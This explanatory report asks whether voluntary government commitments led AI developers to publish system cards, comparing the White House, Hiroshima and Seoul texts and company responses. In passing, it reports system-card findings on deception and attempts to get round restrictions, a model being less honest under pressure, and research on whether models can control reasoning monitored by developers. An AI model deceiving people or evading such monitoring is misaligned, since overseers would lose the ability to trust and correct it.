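# Government-brokered commitments to publish AI model reports, and whether they spread system cards

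## What system cards are and how a practice spreads between companies

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, where it fails, how staff and outside testers probed it for dangerous behaviour, and which safeguards the company added before release. System cards grew out of model cards, which are much shorter documents that researchers proposed in 2018. By 2026, major releases usually come with a system card, and the longest cards run past 200 pages.

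Over the same years, governments asked AI companies to promise this sort of openness. A government-brokered commitment is a public promise that companies make at a government's request, and that the government announces but cannot legally enforce. The three sets are the White House commitments of 21 July 2023, the G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, added a reporting framework to the Hiroshima code in February 2025.

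Companies may publish system cards because they promised governments they would, because they see other companies doing so, or for reasons of their own. The promises and the cards arrived together, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the promises caused the cards.

### Model cards and system cards

The original proposal came from nine researchers, eight of them at Google. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, were responding to a run of embarrassing discoveries, among them that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. Researchers had found these faults only after companies put the systems to use. The remedy was a record of one or two pages attached to each released model, with nine sections:

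1. model details (who built it, when, which version);
2. intended use, including uses the developer advises against;
3. factors that may change performance, such as demographic group, camera or lighting;
4. metrics;
5. evaluation data;
6. training data;
7. quantitative results;
8. ethical considerations;
9. caveats and recommendations.

The seventh section is the most important. Mitchell and colleagues wanted it to break results down by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide failures for, say, older women. They did not ask companies to give up trade secrets. Their two worked examples were narrow tools, one for detecting smiles in photographs and the other for detecting toxic comments.

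A two-page model card is too short for a chatbot that writes software, answers medical questions and operates a computer. Such a product also includes standing instructions from the company, filters that block some requests, and connections to other software, so users never interact with the model alone. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system and not just in the model. Under the paper's scheme, a model card is either part of a system card or a document linked from it.

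Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, illustrates the difference between a model card and a system card. Anthropic, a leading American developer, released a single trained model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. A card about the model alone would have one entry for both, but Anthropic states which form it examined in each test. It also reports findings about both the model and the wider system. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and the safety instructions on Anthropic's own website reduced the problem.

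After a short introduction on training data and testing methods, the card has seven main parts:

- **Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations** (about 31 pages): whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how far it could automate AI research, and the risk of catastrophic harm from its own misbehaviour.
- **Cyber** (14 pages): how well it finds and exploits software flaws, and how well the safeguards hold.
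- **Safeguards and harmlessness** (18 pages): responses to harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias.
- **Agentic safety** (13 pages): misuse of the model when it acts on a computer, and its resistance to hostile instructions hidden in web pages or files.
- **Alignment assessment** (49 pages): honesty, deception, attempts to get round restrictions, and how far the tests themselves deserve trust.
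- **Model welfare assessment** (27 pages): the model's apparent preferences and signs of distress.
- **Capabilities** (40 pages): scores in coding, mathematics, science, health care and office work.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes some unflattering findings. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". But a system card is still a company's account of its own product, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside groups such as METR, an independent evaluator, contributed some.

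The form of system cards has settled, at least at Anthropic. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the card that followed in November, goes through the same parts in the same order and finds nothing substantively new in the training summary.

Companies name these documents inconsistently, so counting titles gives the wrong picture of how far system cards have spread. The blog post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* uses "model card" and "system card" for the same Anthropic document. In the survey by Sidhpurwala and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Meta had 22 system cards, but many of them explain how Facebook and Instagram rank posts rather than report on a newly released model. The broader term *model report* covers any public document in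 which a developer describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, whatever the company calls it.

System cards can also change after publication, so their dates need care. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September as a web page with a change log. By the end of the month it had corrected a set of health scores and added appendices on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on an agent product. The appendices give a public account of these additions but are not separate cards, so whether a count records missing cards depends on how strictly it defines a card.

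### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from all its models, including ones it has not built yet. The company sets risk thresholds in the framework and says what it will do when a model crosses one. It then reports how a particular model measured against those thresholds in that model's system card.

Under Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher CB-2 threshold if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model.

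OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) uses it to assess the model in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with levels named High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, so the framework required OpenAI to add safeguards even for use inside the company.

A company can have a detailed framework and publish nothing about a given model, or publish a long card without having a framework. The distinction matters for judging companies' promises to governments, because the White House commitments include one on model reports, while the Seoul commitments centre on frameworks.

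### Three channels between organisations

DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000) is the standard sociological account of why organisations in the same line of work come to look alike. They begin with the paradox that managers make their organisations more similar by acting rationally to change them. They argue that the main force behind this had moved from market competition to the state and the professions, and they describe three processes, which they call coercive, mimetic and normative.

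Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, above all governments, which exert it most obviously through law. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which includes the use of outside testers, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice attached to the European Union's AI Act. A voluntary commitment is a much weaker form of the same pressure. A government cannot fine a company for breaking one, but it can embarrass the company or legislate later. Because laws were in place by 2026, a company that publishes a system card today may be obeying a statute, so the useful evidence on voluntary commitments comes mostly from 2023 to 2025.

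Mimetic pressure is imitation under uncertainty. When nobody knows the right way to do something, copying a respected rival takes little effort and is easy to defend. There is no agreed method, for example, for checking whether a model can control the written reasoning that its developers use to monitor it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published results on that question two days apart, and both used the word "controllability". Imitation would produce this kind of resemblance, but the resemblance does not show whether either company copied the other or whether both drew on the same research.

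That last possibility is the normative channel, in which people who share a training, read the same papers and move between the same employers carry their standards with them. The model card, for example, began as a conference paper rather than a company policy or a regulation. Mitchell and colleagues appealed to practices in other professions, such as the datasheets that accompany electronic components and the reporting rules of medical research. But years after the proposal, Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that over half the repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had incomplete documentation. Professional expectation alone does not seem to have been enough there, though most of those uploads come from people with far less at stake than a leading developer.

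Companies can also adopt the same practice without influencing one another, a possibility that DiMaggio and Powell's account leaves out. When it starts to rain, everyone on a street puts up an umbrella at about the same moment because of the rain, not because they are copying each other. AI companies faced similar customers, critics and worries about their models at about the same time. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to gain from publishing, because buyers could then choose the right model for their purpose.

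The three explanations to compare do not exactly match the three channels. The first is government pledges, a soft kind of coercion. The second is peer emulation, in which a company adopts a practice because rival or admired companies have adopted it. The third is each company's own choice. Professional norms can look like company choice, when employees persuade their own management to publish, or like emulation, when employees bring the habit from a previous employer.

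### The counterfactual problem

Suppose a company signs a commitment in July and publishes its first system card in October. The pledge may have caused the card, or the company may have been planning the card since spring and signed because the pledge required nothing new. The pledge's effect is impossible to know because no one can observe what the company would have done in those months without signing.

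Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not is the natural substitute, and it can mislead badly. Take an invented case with ten signatories and ten other companies. Eight of the signatories publish reports and three of the others do, a gap of five. Now suppose that six of the eight would have published anyway. The pledge then produced two reports, and the other three in the gap reflect the fact that more willing companies signed in the first place:

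*observed gap (5) = effect of the pledge on signatories (2) + difference that existed already (3)*

The five is the only observed figure. Its split into two and three depends on the six, which is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The second term is probably large for AI companies, because a firm has little reason to sign a promise it does not mean to keep, and officials who want signatures have good reason to ask for things that companies already do.

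Comparing signatories with non-signatories can also understate a pledge's effect. If the pledge pushes a few leading companies to publish and the rest copy them, non-signatories publish too, and the gap between the two groups shrinks. In that case the pledge spreads the practice through emulation, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two was responsible.

Timing alone doesn't clearly show whether the White House commitments caused system cards to spread. In July 2023, the month of the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which they could compare practices. If companies published many more cards that autumn, either event could explain the increase.

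Three kinds of evidence could help distinguish between the explanations. One is the order in which companies published their first reports, provided one checks what each company published before it signed. Another is what companies that never signed have done. The most useful is probably the response when a company releases a major model without a card. The reactions of governments, rivals and the company itself are on the public record, and they can help show whether people can hold the company to its pledge.

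| If the main cause is… | First reports should… | Companies that never signed should… | After a missed report… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pledges | come soon after signing, with few before it | publish less, or later, than comparable signatories | officials cite the pledge, and the company publishes late or answers for the breach |
| Peer emulation | follow a prominent rival's report, whatever the date of signing | publish as well, in a format close to their rivals' | rivals and researchers object; the company catches up, or others start skipping reports too |
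| Company choice | follow the company's own events, such as a new safety framework or a riskier model | vary widely, according to their customers and strategy | the company publishes when it suits, gives its own reasons, and may do the same again |

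## What the companies promised governments they would publish

A system card can count as the result of a pledge only if the pledge called for one. Of the three texts, only the White House commitments contain a direct promise by named companies to publish a report on each major new model, and a scope clause exempts many models. The G7's Hiroshima code recommends a very similar report, but companies did not sign it. The companies that signed in Seoul promised a different document, a safety framework, by a fixed date.

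### The sixth White House commitment

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists their eight promises: safety testing by staff and outsiders, sharing information about risks, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated images and sound, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

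Public reporting is the sixth. The companies promise a report for "all new significant model public releases within scope", and each report should include:

1. the safety evaluations that the company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities;
2. serious weaknesses in performance that affect what people should use the model for;
3. the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
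4. the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave so that the company can judge whether it is fit to release.

In the first commitment, the companies also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same reports.

A company could cover these four items in a few pages, since the commitment sets no minimum length or level of detail. The companies "commit" to publish the reports, but the reports only "should" include the items. Nothing in the commitment calls for the model welfare assessment in Anthropic's 2026 card, so at least that part of the modern system card has some other origin.

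The only exception concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, which companies need to report only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". If a company finds that its model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, for example, it can leave out the model's instructions, which would be reckless to publish. It must still publish the rest of the report, and it could presumably state its conclusion about biological risk without the details. But each company decides what is responsible to disclose, and the commitment does not require it to mention that it has left something out. The introduction to the same document gives companies a duty to make the results of their risk assessments public, without this exception.

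The companies also did not define a "significant" release, so it is unclear whether a minor update to an existing model needs a report. A model that a company uses only in-house does not need one, because the company has not released it to the public. The companies set no deadline either, so one that published its report three months after launch would have met the promise's literal terms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored the signatories' conduct against their promises, found the wording often so vague that both the intent and the necessary steps were unclear.

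In the second commitment, the companies promised to set up or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards, and four of the seven founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month. If companies later picked up reporting habits from each other there, the pledge would be partly responsible.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House announced on 26 July 2024 that Apple had joined, bringing the total to sixteen.

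### Which models the promise covers

The September companies accepted a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Its sixth commitment has exactly the same wording as the July one but covers a different set of models.

The July promise covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The models given as examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. No company owed a report on these or any other model already on the market. In the September version, the comparison is with the signing company's own most advanced model.

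Suppose a single score could measure a model's overall power, and the strongest model on the market scores 85. A signatory whose previous best model scored 60 releases one that scores 75. Under the July text, the company has not promised a report on the new model, because the model is weaker than the strongest one on the market. Under the September text, it has promised one, because the new model is stronger than the company's own previous best.

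The Seoul commitments apply to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The same model is outside this definition too, because its score of 75 does not match the leader's 85. A model that tied with the leader would meet the Seoul definition but not the July clause, which covers only models that beat the leader.

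| Score of the new model | July 2023 text: above 85? | September 2023 text: above 60? | Seoul definition: at least 85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | outside | outside | outside |
| 75 | outside | inside | outside |
| 85 | outside | inside | inside |
| 90 | inside | inside | inside |

Oddly, the leading developers, which signed in July, accepted a narrower duty than September signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce, which promised a report whenever they improve on their own best model. Presumably the White House changed the clause because most of the September companies were not near the frontier and would otherwise have had almost nothing to report. When it announced Apple's signature, the White House did not specify which of the two texts Apple had accepted.

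The table assumes that the "current" frontier moves as new models come out. The July clause could also mean the frontier as it stood in July 2023, and the list of named models supports that reading. The difference grows with time. Suppose that two years later the best model on the market scores 120 and a July signatory releases one that scores 100. The company would have to publish a report if the frontier were fixed at 85, but not if it had moved to 120. On the fixed reading, practically every major release by a leading developer would by now be in scope.

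Neither text has a test for "overall more powerful", and one model may be better than another at programming but worse at medicine. The Seoul definition is similarly unclear, because a company can argue about which capabilities a model has to match and how closely. The Seoul definition also leaves out specialised image generators, which the July text includes. The September clause compares a new model with the best one the company has produced, whether or not the company has released it. A company that kept a stronger model in-house could therefore sell its second-best without owing a report.

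When a July signatory releases a model without a report, critics can call it a breach only if the model beat everything else on the market or if they take the fixed reading. A July signatory that publishes a card for a model that trails a rival's may be doing more than it promised. The pledge might still be the reason it published, since few executives are likely to check the scope clause before each launch.

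### The Hiroshima code

The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates the code to 30 October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, drew up the code under Japan's presidency. The third of its eleven recommended actions is to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of advanced AI systems and on where people should and should not use them.

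Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should publish "transparency reports" with meaningful information on all new significant releases. The suggested contents follow the four White House items in the same order: evaluations, limitations, effects on society, and red-teaming results. The G7 added that the evaluations should also cover risks to human rights and that the discussion of social effects should include threats to privacy. It also added that developers should keep their reports up to date and write them clearly enough for both users and businesses that build on the model to understand its output.

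The G7 code's third action has no exception for dangerous information, though the fourth, on sharing information, has one for intellectual property. The G7 had little need of exceptions, because it introduces the contents with "for example" and asks organisations to follow every action only in proportion to the risks. The code also has no scope test like the White House's. It is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", and the company in the example above could reasonably decide either that it is covered or that it isn't.

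Accounts differ on whether companies signed the code or only endorsed it. The British government, announcing the Seoul commitments in 2024, listed the code among "existing commitments" alongside the White House ones. A few passages support that reading by having organisations "commit" to something, such as paying attention to chemical and biological risks, though most of the actions use "should". The G7, however, describes the document as voluntary guidance, "calls on" organisations to follow it, and refers to organisations that "may endorse" it. It provides no place for a company to sign and no list of companies that did. In their joint statement, the leaders of the G7 (2023) "welcome" the code, which also fits a document that sets out advice.

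In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI wrote that it had "signed up to" the White House commitments in July, and that it and a group of other leading AI companies "support" the Hiroshima code. But further down it wrote that the code "commits us" to high standards. Inflection and others endorsed the code publicly, but there was nothing for them to sign.

This makes the code hard to use as evidence. A company that endorsed it and then did not publish a report would be ignoring advice it had publicly praised, but it would not be breaking a promise like those made to the White House. There was also no official list of endorsers in 2023, so nobody can compare the companies that endorsed the code with those that did not. The G7 governments did promise proposals for monitoring, which led to the OECD reporting framework of February 2025.

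### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names sixteen companies. Nine of them had already signed commitments at the White House: the seven that signed in July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM. The remaining seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI from the United States.

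The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The commitments set a due date for only one named document. The companies undertake to show that they have kept their commitments by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The substance of the framework is in paragraphs I to V, where the company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and at other stages. It will set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it will not develop or deploy the model. It will also keep investing in its ability to do these things. In paragraph VI, the company promises to assign people and resources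 to the work.

The British government asked for frameworks only from companies that had not already published one. Anna Makanju of OpenAI noted in the same press release that OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. The ministers' statements also concern policies, not individual models. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the companies would provide transparency and accountability "on their plans to develop safe AI".

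Model reports appear once, in a sentence where the companies affirm that they will implement "current best practices". The eight practices listed are the White House commitments, in the same order and with slightly different wording. The sixth is again public reporting of capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, but the companies no longer promise a report for every significant release or list the four things a report should contain. A company could claim to have followed the practice by pointing to almost any public description of its models.

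Officials called model reports a current best practice, which implied that responsible companies already published them. The White House commitments may have worked, or the leading companies may have been publishing reports anyway.

Paragraph VII comes closest to a duty to publish results. In it the companies promise "public transparency" on how they implement paragraphs I to VI. Since paragraph I includes assessing a model's risks before deployment, one can argue that a company should publish each assessment, which would amount to much of a system card. But paragraphs I to VI are mostly about processes, so a company could answer that one general account of its methods is enough. The second reading fits the text better. If the companies had meant to promise a report with every release, they could have reused the White House wording.

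The exceptions in paragraph VII are also wider than the White House one. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The sixth White House commitment has no exception for commercial secrecy. Under Seoul, the company again judges for itself whether the exception applies, and could decide, for instance, that rivals would learn too much from its test results. The signatories did agree that they should still share fuller details with trusted actors, such as their home governments, where appropriate, which the sixth commitment does not include. That may be useful to officials, but it does not spread system cards, because the public never sees those details.

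In paragraph VIII, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework, and whether they are following it. Because of the words "if at all", a company with no outside scrutiny can meet the promise by saying it has none.

The list later grew to twenty. The British government updated its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025 to add more organisations. The news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the Californian company Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. The frameworks were due three days later, when the French summit opened.

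Ten companies signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Six others, including Apple and Adobe, signed only the White House commitments. Another ten, including xAI, Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories, signed only the Seoul commitments, so their only signed promise about model reports is one item in a list of best practices. The Chinese developer DeepSeek signed neither set of commitments.

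### The three texts compared

| | White House commitments (2023) | Hiroshima code (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document required | Report on each new significant public release within scope | Report on each new significant release, as a recommendation | Safety framework; model reports only as a listed best practice |
| Deadline | None | None, but developers should keep reports up to date | February 2025 for the framework; none for model reports |
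| Format | None; four kinds of content | None; four similar kinds of content, as examples | None; the framework needs thresholds, safeguards and procedures |
| Monitor | None | None in 2023; OECD reporting framework from February 2025 | None; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The White House commitments are strongest on what a model report should contain, while the Seoul commitments are strongest on when something is due. In February 2025, an outsider could check whether each Seoul signatory had published a framework. Checking the White House promise is harder because the outsider must first decide whether each model was in scope, whether its release was significant, and how late a report can be. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* calls the lack of monitoring a key design flaw. Companies made their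 promises in public, but the paper found no mechanism for checking them or for telling the public what had happened.

### After the change of administration

Joe Biden's term ended in January 2025, and the White House page that announced Apple's signature is now archived as "historical material" and no longer updated. The companies' promise did not formally end with his presidency, since they had said it would last until regulation on the same issues came into force. But the officials who had asked for it had left office, and they had not set up a body to oversee it.

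Donald Trump's administration obtained its own pledge on 29 September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which had all signed in July 2023, were not among the six companies. As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

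- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors.

None of the four includes a public model report. The accord mentions reports, but under the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the internal teams and the auditors send them to the board committee. A company could meet every term of this pledge without publishing anything about its models, though it could choose to publish what the auditors find.

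The accord is no easier to enforce than its predecessors. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps in the accord. This will make the accord's own effect hard to isolate. The signatories left room for the steps to become law later.

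The new pledge improves on the White House commitments of 2023 by setting dates. The six companies agreed in early December to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have to announce only the roadmap, which concerns their safety controls in general rather than any particular model.

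## The view that the government commitments spread system cards

By the middle of 2023, five years after researchers proposed model cards, there was still no agreement on what a report on a general-purpose chatbot should contain. Then seven competitors agreed on the same day to report the same things: safety evaluations, serious weaknesses, effects on society and red-teaming results. People who credit the pledges see that list as a common minimum. The pledges also eased a commercial problem. A company that describes its model's faults gives its rivals material to use against it, so each company would rather let another go first. If all of them promise at once, the first to publish is at less of a disadvantage.

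The promise also made it riskier to release a model without a report. Before July 2023, a company that did so was just being private, but afterwards critics could accuse it of breaking its word to the president. He had called the commitments "real" and "concrete", as Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recalled a year later. Journalists and senators can more easily press a company on a standard it has already accepted.

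The last argument for the commitments is that they can give lawmakers an example to study during the years it takes to pass legislation. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than a statute and let policymakers see a prototype in action. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, called them "a foundation" for work with policymakers and with governments around the world. On this view, a pledge can succeed even if companies comply poorly, because it sets the terms that a law later enforces.

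These claims can be partly checked. If the list worked as a common minimum, companies' reports should resemble it. If the pledges made it harder for companies to stay silent, companies should have an answer when someone asks about their reports. If the pledges helped lead to laws, those laws should contain what the pledges contained.

### What companies credit to the commitments

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments, a separate accord on AI and elections, or both. It asked them to describe what they had done under each numbered promise. Seven White House signatories replied in January 2025, and their answers on the sixth commitment, public reporting, varied widely.

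| Company | Signed | What it told the Brennan Center about model reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Named five system cards published since signing |
| Google | July 2023 | Named model cards and technical reports for its Gemini and Gemma models |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Planned to provide regular public reports |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Did not mention them |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Replied only about the elections accord |
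| Palantir | September 2023 | Pointed to its general statement on AI ethics |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | Did not mention them |

OpenAI's reply is the best evidence that the pledges spread system cards. The five cards cover the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4's ability to interpret images, GPT-4o, o1 and the video generator Sora. DALL-E 3 clearly called for a report, since the July 2023 text had named DALL-E 2 as the frontier for images. The reply also describes what a system card contains, following the four items of the sixth commitment in the same order and almost the same words. OpenAI may have been designing its cards around the list, or whoever drafted the reply may have borrowed the White House's wording to make existing cards look like compliance. OpenAI had already published a system card for GPT-4 before it signed, so the pledge did not introduce the company to the format.

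Google described its pledges as "building on work that we started back in 2014". On reporting, it said it had updated its model card website to include generative models. Google seems to have been extending a programme it already had, perhaps with some encouragement.

The remaining answers are weaker. Schrantz (2025), who replied for Amazon, wrote that the company was investing in safety "in line with those commitments" and gave red-teaming, partnerships and the labelling of AI-generated content as examples. The Brennan Center had asked about each numbered commitment, so Amazon had good reason to mention any model reports under the sixth, though it may have published some and not thought to list them. Palantir had a fair excuse, since it mostly builds software around other companies' models. Inflection, which signed in July 2023 and whose business was its own models, had no such excuse for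 still planning its reports eighteen months later.

The exchange gives some support to the claim that the commitments made it harder for companies to stay silent. An outside group with no legal powers got written answers from large companies, and it could ask because they had signed commitments. But a poor answer seems to have had few consequences. Inflection wrote "we plan to" and Amazon skipped the question, and neither faced a penalty.

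The good answers also deserve less weight because the Brennan Center asked companies what they had done to align with the commitments, which encouraged them to list anything that fitted. Under the eighth commitment, on using AI for society's greatest challenges, Google listed a map of a piece of the human brain. The map came out of more than ten years of research, so a pledge from 2023 did not cause it. Google's model cards could also be on the list because they fitted, rather than because the pledge led Google to publish them.

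Anthropic keeps a public page that matches its practices with its promises. In the November 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it published a model card or an addendum with each new model, and tied this practice to the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and a separate business pledge made in Seoul. That entry omits the 2023 White House commitments, although they are the only one of these texts in which Anthropic had directly promised a report on each major new model. The omission may reflect only how someone organised the page, because Anthropic included the White House commitments in a list at the end without matching them with any practice. The July 2026 version, in which Anthropic refers to system cards as well as model cards, has the same three texts in that entry.

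OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that Anthropic took down the White House commitments without announcing it in early 2025, after the change of administration. All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* reported that Anthropic then said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing where its work matched them. Anthropic kept publishing system cards throughout, so by then, at least, the practice did not depend on displaying the commitments on its website.

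The pledges better explain the tracking page itself. When it launched the site, Anthropic said it was responding to a "proliferation of diverse documentation requirements" across transparency initiatives and voluntary commitments. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* put the number of promises at 72 in sixteen months. A company with that many promises to track needs some kind of register. But Anthropic's reason for building a register of promises doesn't explain why it publishes reports on its models.

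*MIT Technology Review* had the same difficulty in July 2024, when it surveyed the first seven signatories' progress a year after their pledge. It found more red-teaming and more work on watermarks for AI-generated content. But it was unclear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have done these things anyway, according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024).

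A longer or more careful survey would probably not have settled whether the commitments spread system cards. The sixth commitment has no deadline, so there is no date around which to look for a burst of new reports, and even a large effect would be hard to detect.

### Safety frameworks as a comparison

The Seoul commitments make a better test, because they had a due date. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit opened on 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, joined the commitments late. The other ten were among the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024, which divide as follows:

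| When the company published a framework | Original Seoul signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Naver | 1 |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) | 6 |
| Not on METR's list of published frameworks | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, IBM, Samsung | 6 |

Thirteen companies signed without having a framework, and seven of them later published one. Six of those seven published theirs in the month of the deadline, including five in the first ten days of that month.

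This cluster is hard to explain without the pledge. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, so any company that wanted to copy a rival had more than a year to do it. Separate company decisions don't explain the timing either, because an Emirati technology group, a Canadian start-up and three large American companies had no shared business reason to publish in the same ten days.

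The cluster of publications is stronger evidence that the deadline affected when companies published than that it caused them to publish at all. Microsoft, for example, might have been working on a framework for the summer and brought it forward. But the deadline probably produced some frameworks that would not otherwise exist, because few companies had published one in the previous year and a half, and it seems unlikely that all six were already on course to do so within a few months.

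The Seoul promise was to publish one document, a framework, by the date of a summit where ministers and journalists would be asking about it. The sixth White House commitment set no date. The frameworks therefore support defenders of the pledges by showing that a voluntary promise can make companies publish, but the promise that worked had a deadline and covered frameworks rather than system cards.

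Seven of the thirteen companies missed the deadline, with no formal consequence. xAI published its draft later that month. The other six have no framework on the list, although METR notes that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Two of those six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still lacked a full framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies.

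The index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed in Seoul and companies that did not. Mistral, which had signed, and DeepSeek, which had not, both got an F for their safety frameworks. Z.ai, which had signed, and Alibaba Cloud, which had not, both got a D-. The five companies with better grades had all signed, but all were large American developers, which differ from the rest in many other ways. Signing seems to have made little difference to companies that were not otherwise inclined to write a framework.

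### Whether the frameworks had substance

A company facing a deadline can also publish a document that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

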